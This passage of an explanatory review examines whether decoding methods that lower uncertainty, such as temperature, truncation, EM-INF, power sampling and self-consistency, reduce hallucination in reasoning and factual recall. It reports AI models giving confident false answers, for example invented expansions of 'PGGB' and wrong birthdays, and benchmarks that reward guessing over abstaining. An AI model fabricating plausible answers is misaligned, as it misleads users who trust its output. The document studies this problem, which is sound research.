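# Whether decoding methods that reduce uncertainty reduce hallucination in reasoning and factual question answering

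## What decoding, entropy and hallucination mean

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Decoding is the procedure that uses those probabilities to produce an answer. Whoever runs the model can change the decoding method without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Many popular methods tend to choose text that the model rates as likely. They appeal partly because people hope that likelier text is more often correct, in which case a model that stays close to its likelier outputs should make fewer things up.

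Whether reducing uncertainty reduces hallucination may well depend on the task. The rules of school algebra recur throughout a model's training text, so a decent model will usually give the correct next step more probability than any particular mistake. Cutting back the unlikely options should then remove mostly mistakes. An obscure person's birthday, however, can't be worked out from a rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between patterns such as grammar and spelling, which models can learn and seldom get wrong, and dates missing from the training text, which no pattern can supply. For such a date, the model has only a spread of probability over plausible answers. Favouring the most likely one makes the model's answer more consistent, but there is no obvious reason why it should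 make the answer more accurate.

### From probabilities to text

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may receive DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding method picks one to add to the text. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, depending on the random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

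The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that any distribution over whole documents has an equivalent set of next-token probabilities. Statistically, then, and setting aside computing limits, generating text one token at a time does not in itself cause false statements. It does matter for decoding, because a rule that acts on one token at a time ignores later tokens, and the most likely answer may not begin with the most likely first token.

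Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the options. For options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equal. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a birthday about which a model has no information at all, with 365 equally likely dates, has about 8.5.

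The best-known way to lower entropy is the temperature setting, $T$. It raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the formula squares them to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the second-to-last row below.

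| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.56 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| towards 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution by moving probability towards the options that were already more likely, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. Neither changes the order of the options. Sharpening can raise the probability of option A from 50% to 66% while lowering that of option B from 30% to 24%, and as the temperature approaches 0, these probabilities approach 100% and 0%. This makes a right answer more likely if A is right and less likely if B is right. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, because the formula does not depend on which option is right.

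Entropy depends on what counts as an option. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings with one meaning. A model can therefore have high entropy over wordings even when all the likely wordings give the same answer. The paper's measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that imply one another and is calculated over the groups.

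### Hallucination, confabulation and plain mistakes

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none was an abstention, such as "I don't know" or a request for context.

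*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two kinds. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or have no basis in them, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's input or contradict the rest of the output, such as a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region. Defining a hallucination as a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact covers both kinds.

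Confabulation is a narrower term than hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change the answer. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect) under identical instructions. Another example comes from Llama 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, on the function of the protein STARD10. Four samples gave four functions from different parts of cell biology, and only one was anywhere near the reference answer, that the protein transfers lipids. Their definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a common misconception, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

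This definition is awkward for studying decoding because it relies on variation between answers, which the decoding method itself affects. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew the date. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Greedy decoding would have produced the same date every time, very probably a wrong one. This would have removed the most obvious sign of confabulation, an answer that changes with the random seed, although rewording the question might still have revealed it. The user would have been no better informed, and perhaps worse informed, because people tend to take consistency as a sign of knowledge. Evaluations therefore need to count correct, false and consistent answers separately.

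Papers disagree about whether mistakes in reasoning count as hallucinations. Huang and colleagues include an example in which a model correctly derives 2x = 8 from 2x + 3 = 11, then concludes that x = 3. They classify this as a logical inconsistency, a type of faithfulness hallucination. Kalai and Vempala, by contrast, separate arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, from systematic ones such as 572 < 120523. They note that mistakes about systematic facts may not be hallucinations at all, since people often class them as reasoning or arithmetic errors. The 2025 preprint treats a miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK as an intrinsic hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the prompt, but maintains that not all errors are hallucinations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, still uses the term broadly and lists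 reasoning failures among the forms of hallucination.

This is partly a dispute about terminology, but it affects how experiments should be read. If a slip in algebra counts as a hallucination, then any decoding method that improves arithmetic "reduces hallucination", even if the model invents just as many birthdays as before. The miscounted Ds also show that the two kinds of error can need different fixes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. Spelling out a name can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data. The two kinds of error do overlap, though. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on mathematical word problems, and a calculation that gives a different result on each run is arbitrary in exactly their sense.

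### Three kinds of task

In multi-step reasoning, the model must derive an answer through a chain of steps, and the question itself usually contains most of the information it needs. MATH, a collection of competition problems, is a typical benchmark. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists the 500-problem version of MATH under "legacy evaluations", along with the 2025 AIME competition and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. An old benchmark is still adequate for comparing two decoding methods on one model. A more serious limitation is that MATH and GPQA give no credit for "I don't know", so their scores measure only accuracy.

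Factual recall means that a model answers from what its weights store, without documents or search. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally give as many correct answers and as few incorrect ones as possible. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and 25 counts as partly correct. The instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

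In the third kind of task, the model answers questions about documents it is given. AA-Paperclip, which Artificial Analysis uses in an index for models that make decisions, consists of 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers, each with facts to extract. Because the documents contain the evidence, a checker can compare the answer with the source, and Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that hallucinations must occur here. Models still hallucinate, even when told to use only the source. A useful measure is the fabrication rate, which is how often a model invents an answer when asked about something that is not in the documents or does not exist.

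### Why accuracy and hallucination rate are different scores

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It counts abstentions the same as false answers, so it rewards guessing. For example, a model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but it gets no credit for saying "I don't know."

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models each have the answers to the same 40 stored in their weights. On the other 60, a guess is right one time in ten. The first model guesses on all 60 and gets 6 right. The second guesses on 10, gets 1 right, and abstains on the other 50.

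| | Always guesses | Often abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 41 |
| False | 54 | 9 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 46% | 41% |
| False answers, as a share of all questions | 54% | 9% |
| False answers, as a share of answers given | 54% | 18% |
| False answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 15% |

The model with the lower accuracy gives a sixth as many false answers. OpenAI reports a similar result on SimpleQA. Its o4-mini model would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard, with 24% right against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

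The last three rows of the table are all things that people call a hallucination rate, and they can tell quite different stories. Jackson and colleagues use the last one. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

On their benchmark, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, against 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. These rates work out to about 49 false answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and about 22 for Haiku. Leaving partly correct answers aside, somewhat over half of the answers each model gave were false. Haiku had the lower hallucination rate because it answered less often. That helps a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, but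 it did not make the answers Haiku gave more trustworthy.

Abstention can also give models with equal knowledge different hallucination rates, since a model that declined every question would never hallucinate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave responses that matched the entity's description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, and Llama's abstentions account for almost all of the difference. GPT-oss-20B abstained too much, declining to answer 56% of the questions.

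Among newer systems, the most accurate model is still not the one with the lowest hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which uses an updated version of the AA-Omniscience questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is not far behind Gemini, at 8%. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October counts accuracy and non-hallucination as separate components and gives accuracy twice the weight.

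A change of procedure can also lower both accuracy and the rate of false answers without changing a model's weights. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judge whether its two responses agreed. The system gave the first response if they agreed and abstained otherwise. Correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, and false answers, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 28% to 9%.

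## How decoding methods reduce a model's uncertainty

Decoding methods that reduce uncertainty differ mainly in the unit they work on. Some change the choice of a single token, while others compare reasoning steps or whole answers, or take a vote among final answers. The unit matters because a method can make every token choice more certain and still leave the model's answers more varied than before. All of these methods rely on the model's own probabilities or samples and don't check facts against an outside source, so they can help only where the model already favors the true answer.

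### Choosing tokens

Greedy decoding removes all entropy from each token choice. Truncation is a milder method that deletes the least likely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from what remains. The usual reason for truncating is that the vocabulary is large, about 150,000 tokens in the Qwen2.5 models, and nearly all of those tokens are bad choices at any given point. If the bad tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 500-token answer has a 99% chance of including at least one.

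The common truncation rules differ in where they make the cut. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, describe several of them:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds p.
- Min-p keeps every token with at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability.

The p-less rule has no setting to choose. It adds up the squares of all the token probabilities and keeps every token whose probability is at least that sum. If five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the sum is 0.325, so only the first token is kept.

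| Rule | Tokens kept | Top token's new probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 5 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4 | 0.53 | 1.72 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.25 | 3 | 0.59 | 1.38 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| p-less | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The sum of squares, 0.325 here, is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the distribution are the same. Tan and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a randomly drawn token is correct, which treats the model's distribution as the best available estimate of which token is right. This is reasonable if the model is well calibrated, but much less so otherwise.

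Removing the least likely tokens never raises entropy, but sometimes it hardly lowers it. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates equal probability, and treat each date as a single token. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps 329 dates. Min-p and p-less keep them all, because no date is less likely than any other. Top-k keeps only k dates, but there is no reason to expect the true one to be among them. Truncation is good at removing tokens that are much less likely than the rest, but it can't reliably remove false dates when the model gives them the same probability as the true one.

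Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, lower entropy directly. Two of their three methods train the model, which changes its weights. The third, EM-INF, works during decoding. It adjusts the logits, the raw scores $z_i$ from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

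Before each token, EM-INF treats the logits as free numbers and changes them by gradient descent, which means moving them in small steps in the direction that lowers some quantity fastest. The quantity is

$$L = \max(H(p), \delta)$$

where $H$ is the entropy in natural-log units (nats) and $\delta$ is a floor. Once the entropy reaches the floor, $L$ stops changing and so do the logits. Without a floor, the procedure would end up close to greedy decoding. Agarwal and colleagues found that floors between 0.1 and 0.5 worked best and that 5 to 15 steps were enough. The method then samples a token from the adjusted distribution. It needs only one pass through the model per token, like ordinary decoding.

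A step of size $\eta$ changes each logit as follows:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i(\ln p_i + H)$$

The bracketed term is positive only for tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$. In the five-token example, $e^{-H}$ is 0.26, so the top token's logit rises and the other four fall. The fourth token's logit falls by $0.097\eta$ but the fifth's by only $0.083\eta$, because the factor $p_i$ makes the change smaller for very unlikely tokens. The gap between the two therefore narrows slightly. With large enough steps, tokens below the top one can change rank, which never happens with temperature.

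Agarwal and colleagues prove that EM-INF never changes which token is most probable. Greedy decoding would therefore give the same text with or without it, so the method has an effect only when combined with sampling. It also can't make a correct token the most probable if the model ranks that token second. EM-INF relies on the premise that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when its probability is concentrated.

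The paper compares EM-INF with adaptive temperature, which looks for the highest temperature that brings the entropy down to a target. The target is usually 40% to 60% of the original entropy, subject to the same floor as in EM-INF. Halving the entropy of the five-token distribution takes a temperature of about 0.44, which raises the top token from 50% to 82%. An already concentrated distribution needs little or no change. Adaptive temperature therefore has the most effect where the model is most uncertain, whether at a step in a proof that could continue in several ways or at the first digit of a date the model never learned.

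### Choosing reasoning steps

A single token is often too small a unit to judge. Its entropy may be high only because the next word could be "so" or "thus". *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole reasoning steps, defined as the text between two markers from a fixed list.

The method samples k candidates for the next step, with k set to 2, 4 or 8, scores them, and adds only the best one to the text. This repeats until the model produces an answer in a valid format or reaches 40 steps. A version that uses less compute samples 16 candidates for each of the first three steps and then stops selecting, on the assumption that the early steps set the plan.

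The score is self-certainty. For the token at position $i$, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the uniform distribution $U$ over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and the model's distribution $p_i$:

$$C_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p_i(j)\big)$$

$C_i$ is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the distribution moves away from uniform. A step's score is the average of $C_i$ over its tokens, so length alone doesn't raise or lower it.

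Legrand and colleagues present higher self-certainty as a sign of a more peaked distribution. This is only roughly true, because the formula gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, including those that the model would almost never produce. In a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.24 bits and a self-certainty of 2.1. The probabilities 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001 and 0.0001 have an entropy of 1.0 bit but a self-certainty of 3.6. The second distribution is nearly a coin toss between two tokens, yet its self-certainty is higher because it almost completely rules out the other two. In a real vocabulary, where nearly every token is very unlikely, the score may depend more on how firmly the model rules out implausible tokens than on whether it has settled on one continuation.

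Self-certainty measures how concentrated the model's predictions were at each position, not how likely the chosen tokens were. A step that begins with an unlikely token can still score well if the tokens after it are predictable. For example, a step that starts with a false premise and continues with correct algebra could score well.

### Searching for likely answers

Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model's answers are two tokens long, and the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation, while B has three equally likely ones. The answer beginning with A therefore has a probability of 0.4, and each of the three beginning with B has a probability of 0.2. Greedy decoding chooses B first, so it produces an answer half as probable as the one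 beginning with A.

Beam search, long a standard method in machine translation, reduces this problem by keeping several partial answers at once. At each step, it extends them with possible next tokens and keeps the b extensions with the highest total log-probability. With b = 1, this is greedy decoding. With b = 2, the search in the example keeps both A and B after the first token, then finds that the answer beginning with A is the most probable. Beam search can still miss the mode if the mode's opening is improbable enough to be dropped in the first few steps. It also tends to favour short answers, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Many implementations therefore divide the log-probability by a function of length.

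Best-of-N samples N complete answers and returns the most probable one. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 64 independent samples, scored by the model's own log-probability. In the example, five samples include the answer beginning with A 92% of the time, and best-of-N returns that answer whenever it appears. As N grows, the method becomes more likely to return the mode.

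Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, describe a variant that selects among partial answers during generation. It runs N low-temperature samples in parallel. Every R tokens, it keeps the k partial answers with the highest log-probability and replaces the rest with copies of them. This is similar to beam search with sampled extensions.

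### The power distribution

Search aims at the top of the distribution. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead propose to sample from a sharper version of the whole distribution. They raise the probability of each complete answer $y$ to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescale:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

If one answer is twice as probable as another, setting $\alpha$ to 4 makes it 16 times as probable. An $\alpha$ of 1 changes nothing, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the most probable answer.

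This looks like a temperature of $1/\alpha$, and Karan and Du call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. Temperature applies the power and rescales at every token, whereas the power distribution does so only once, over complete answers. For the next token $x$, with the sums running over every way the answer could continue, the two weights are

$$\text{low temperature: } \Big(\sum_{\text{futures}} p(x, \text{future})\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{power distribution: } \sum_{\text{futures}} p(x, \text{future})^{\alpha}$$

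Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the continuations that could follow a token, then raises the sum to a power. A token therefore gets the same weight whether it leads to one likely answer or to a hundred unlikely ones with the same total probability. The power distribution raises the probability of each continuation to the power before adding them up, which penalises tokens whose probability is spread over many continuations.

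In the two-token example with $\alpha = 2$, low temperature gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so A's share is 0.31. The power distribution also gives A a weight of 0.16, but it gives B a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A's share is 0.57.

| Answer | Unchanged | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its only continuation | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
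| B and its first continuation | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| B and its second continuation | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| B and its third continuation | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Entropy over whole answers (bits) | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.66 |

As the last row shows, lowering the temperature made the first token more predictable but the whole answer slightly less so, because it moved probability from the most likely answer to three less likely ones. The methods can also differ much more than this. If B had 100 equally likely continuations instead of three, A's share would still be 0.31 at temperature 0.5, but 0.98 under the power distribution.

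Whether the power distribution is a better choice than low temperature depends on which answers are correct. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) motivates the power distribution with cases in which the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers combined. If A leads to the correct answer and B to three different wrong answers, the power distribution raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 57%, while low temperature reduces it to 31%.

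But suppose that the three continuations of B are three wordings of the same true answer, and that A leads to a false one. The model starts with a 60% chance of being right. Low temperature raises this to 69%, and the power distribution lowers it to 43%. The effect on uncertainty also reverses if we measure entropy over meanings rather than strings, as in semantic entropy: it falls from 0.97 bits to 0.89 at the lower temperature and rises slightly, to 0.99, under the power distribution. This problem is realistic because long answers have an enormous number of possible wordings, and the power distribution puts a fact that the model can express in many ways at a disadvantage against a falsehood with one stock phrasing.

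### Sampling from the power distribution

The denominator of $\pi_\alpha$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to calculate. The ratio between the probabilities of two particular answers is easy to calculate, though, because the denominator cancels. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant, needs nothing more than such ratios. Karan and Du apply it in stages:

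1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled from the model at temperature $1/\alpha$. They use $\alpha = 4$, so the temperature is 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far. Keep everything before it and sample a new version of everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Accept the new version with the probability given below. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1, until the answer is complete.

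For a current text $x$ and a proposed text $x'$, the acceptance probability is

$$A(x', x) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. The first fraction favours more probable texts. The second corrects for the fact that step 2 already proposes some texts more often than others.

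In the two-token example, suppose for simplicity that step 2 redraws the whole answer from the unsharpened model, with $\alpha = 2$. If the current answer begins with A and the proposal is one of the answers beginning with B, the first fraction is $0.2^2/0.4^2 = 0.25$ and the second is $0.4/0.2 = 2$. Their product is 0.5, so the algorithm accepts the proposal half the time. In the other direction the product is 2, so it always accepts. Over a long enough run, the current answer is the one beginning with A 57% of the time, which matches its probability under the power distribution.

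Ten revisions per block are feasible, but no theorem guarantees that this is long enough. They also take a lot of computation, since each revision rewrites half of the existing text on average. Karan and Du calculate that a 679-token answer, their average on the MATH problems, requires generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The revisions can't run in parallel because each one starts from the result of the last. According to Azizi and colleagues, even a version that revised only the latest block would take at least six times as much computation as ordinary decoding.

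Many of those revisions are probably wasted. A model writing a proof may choose between induction and contradiction in the first few lines, so most randomly chosen positions fall after that choice. Rewriting from there changes the details but not the strategy. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, which has the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) choose positions where the next-token entropy has just risen sharply, on the grounds that such rises often mark a real decision. They adjust the acceptance rule to account for how positions are chosen, so the target distribution stays the same.

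Power-SMC, the method of Azizi and colleagues, grows many answers side by side instead of revising one. SMC stands for sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that represent a distribution by a weighted population of samples. Power-SMC uses 64 candidates by default. Each candidate gains one token at a time, sampled at temperature $1/\alpha$, and has a weight that tracks how far low-temperature sampling has departed from the power distribution. After each token $y_t$, the method multiplies the weight by

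$$\omega_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^\alpha}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})} = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t})^\alpha$$

Here $q$ is the low-temperature distribution, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the sum on the right runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum doesn't depend on which token the method draws. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among sampling rules that don't look ahead, only sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ has this property.

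In the example, when we sample at temperature 0.5, 31% of candidates begin with A and the rest begin with B. All candidates get the same factor for the first token, so it does not change their relative weights. For the second token, the A candidates get a factor of 1 because their continuation is certain, and the B candidates get $3 \times (1/3)^2 = 1/3$. The A candidates' share of the total weight is then $0.308/(0.308 + 0.692/3)$, or 57%.

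A candidate therefore loses weight whenever the model's predictions are spread out. With $\alpha = 4$, the log of the weight falls by three times the Rényi entropy (a relative of ordinary entropy) at every token. The target is defined by the probability of whole answers, but in practice the weights depend on how predictable the text was along the way, which makes the method fairly similar to choosing steps by self-certainty.

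Left alone, a few candidates would soon hold nearly all the weight. Power-SMC monitors this with the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

where the $W_i$ are the weights, scaled to add up to 1. It equals 64 when all 64 weights are equal and 1 when a single candidate has everything. Every 64 tokens, if it has fallen below 32, the method discards low-weight candidates, copies high-weight ones in their place and makes all weights equal again. It also raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, so that an early stretch of uncertainty doesn't eliminate a promising approach before it gets going. At the end it draws one answer at random in proportion to the weights.

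Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, offer a third approach, which is cheaper than Metropolis–Hastings. They show that the power distribution's probability for a next token is proportional to its low-temperature weight times a look-ahead factor:

$$\pi_\alpha(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^\alpha\,\zeta(x_t), \qquad \zeta(x_t) = \sum_{\text{futures}} p(\text{future} \mid x_{\le t})^\alpha$$

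The factor is 1 for token A and 1/3 for token B, so multiplying by it again changes the weights from 0.16 and 0.36 to 0.16 and 0.12. No tokens follow the last token of an answer, so power sampling and low temperature are equivalent there.

Calculating $\zeta$ exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so Ji and colleagues estimate it. They take the few most probable next tokens, sample M continuations of each from the model, raise each continuation's probability to the power $\alpha - 1$, and average the results for each token. They can shorten the continuations to save time. Dividing one estimate by a sum of others introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. They reduce this bias with the jackknife, which repeats the calculation with each continuation left out in turn and combines the results so that the largest part of the bias cancels. The remaining bias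 shrinks in proportion to $1/M^2$.

All three samplers are exact given unlimited computing, but Talwar and colleagues argue that at realistic budgets they mostly just keep the likeliest candidates. In the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, competing blocks differ in log-probability by tens of nats. A difference of ten nats makes one block about 22,000 times as probable as the other, so the sampler nearly always keeps the more probable text and the exact value of $\alpha$ hardly matters. The single most probable continuation similarly dominates the average that Ji and colleagues calculate. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 candidates, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each reset, and by the end all the candidates came from just six distinct openings. Azizi and colleagues themselves report that only about 14 of the 64 candidates typically survive a round of copying.

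This criticism seems right about the mechanism, at least for the settings that Talwar and colleagues examined. The samplers may still be useful, but if they work as a search for likely text, their successes are evidence about likely text in general and not about the power distribution in particular. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues avoid running a sampler for each question by training the model to imitate one. Their method isn't a decoding method, because it changes the model's weights.

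### Voting on final answers

Self-consistency samples several complete solutions, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most frequent answer without using the solutions' probabilities. Two solutions that reach 42 by different routes count as two votes for 42. Voting therefore estimates the probability of each final answer, summed over all the ways of reaching it, and avoids the power distribution's penalty on answers that the model can express in many ways.

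Suppose 60% of a model's solutions end in the correct answer and the rest end in the same wrong answer. A majority vote over five samples returns the correct answer 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 does so 85% of the time. The entropy of the returned answer falls from 0.97 bits with a single sample to 0.90 with five and 0.62 with 25. If 60% of the solutions end in the wrong answer instead, entropy falls by the same amounts, but accuracy drops from 40% with a single sample to 32% with five and 15% with 25.

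Voting only helps if the samples vary. If every sample comes from greedy decoding, all the votes are identical and the result is the greedy answer. Sharpening each sample before voting makes the samples more alike, which partly undermines the vote. Agarwal and colleagues combined EM-INF with self-consistency and found that the benefit shrank as the number of samples grew, which they attributed to the loss of variety.

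Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, biographies are harder, and Agarwal and colleagues treat self-consistency as inapplicable to code. Self-consistency also always returns an answer, even when the samples disagree. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a vote would have tied, and any tie-breaking rule would have returned a false date. Self-consistency discards the useful information in that disagreement, whereas the two-answer procedure that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA uses it by abstaining when the samples disagree.

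## When theory says that likelier answers are more accurate

Favouring likely answers can raise accuracy only if likely answers tend to be right. Researchers usually make this precise with calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model gives to answers match how often those answers are right. *Hard Gate Knowledge Distillation* (2022) defines it so that predictions made with probability 0.7 should be correct 70% of the time. If this holds for every candidate answer, not just the most likely one (the mode), simple algebra gives the accuracy of sampling and of always returning the mode. Unless a source is named, the algebra and worked examples below use invented probabilities and are not published findings.

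### If the model is calibrated

Suppose a question has $n$ possible final answers, counting all wordings of an answer as one, and the model gives them probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Calibration then means that, over all the questions where the model has these same probabilities, answer $i$ is right with frequency $p_i$. Sampling picks answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that answer is right with probability $p_i$, so

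$$\text{accuracy of sampling} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad \text{accuracy of the mode} = p_{\max}$$

When sharpening moves a small amount of probability $d$ from answer $j$ to a likelier answer $i$, the expected accuracy changes by

$$d\,(p_i - p_j) \ge 0$$

Sharpening a calibrated model's distribution over final answers, whether slightly or all the way, therefore never lowers its expected accuracy.

The gain is limited, though. The sum of squares is at least $p_{\max}^2$, because that is one of its terms, so

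$$p_{\max} - \sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; p_{\max}(1 - p_{\max}) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}$$

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves the same bounds on the sum of squares, and uses that sum to measure how often a model gives the same answer to redrawn versions of a chart. For decoding, the bounds mean that a calibrated model gains at most 25 percentage points in accuracy. The gain comes close to that limit only when the model gives about half the probability to one answer and spreads the rest thinly over many others. For example, if the top answer has probability 0.5 and a hundred others have 0.005 each, accuracy rises from 25.25% when sampling to 50% when always choosing the top answer.

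| Case | Probabilities | Entropy removed (bits) | Sampling is right | The mode is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-remembered fact | one at 0.6, eight at 0.05 | 2.2 | 38% | 60% |
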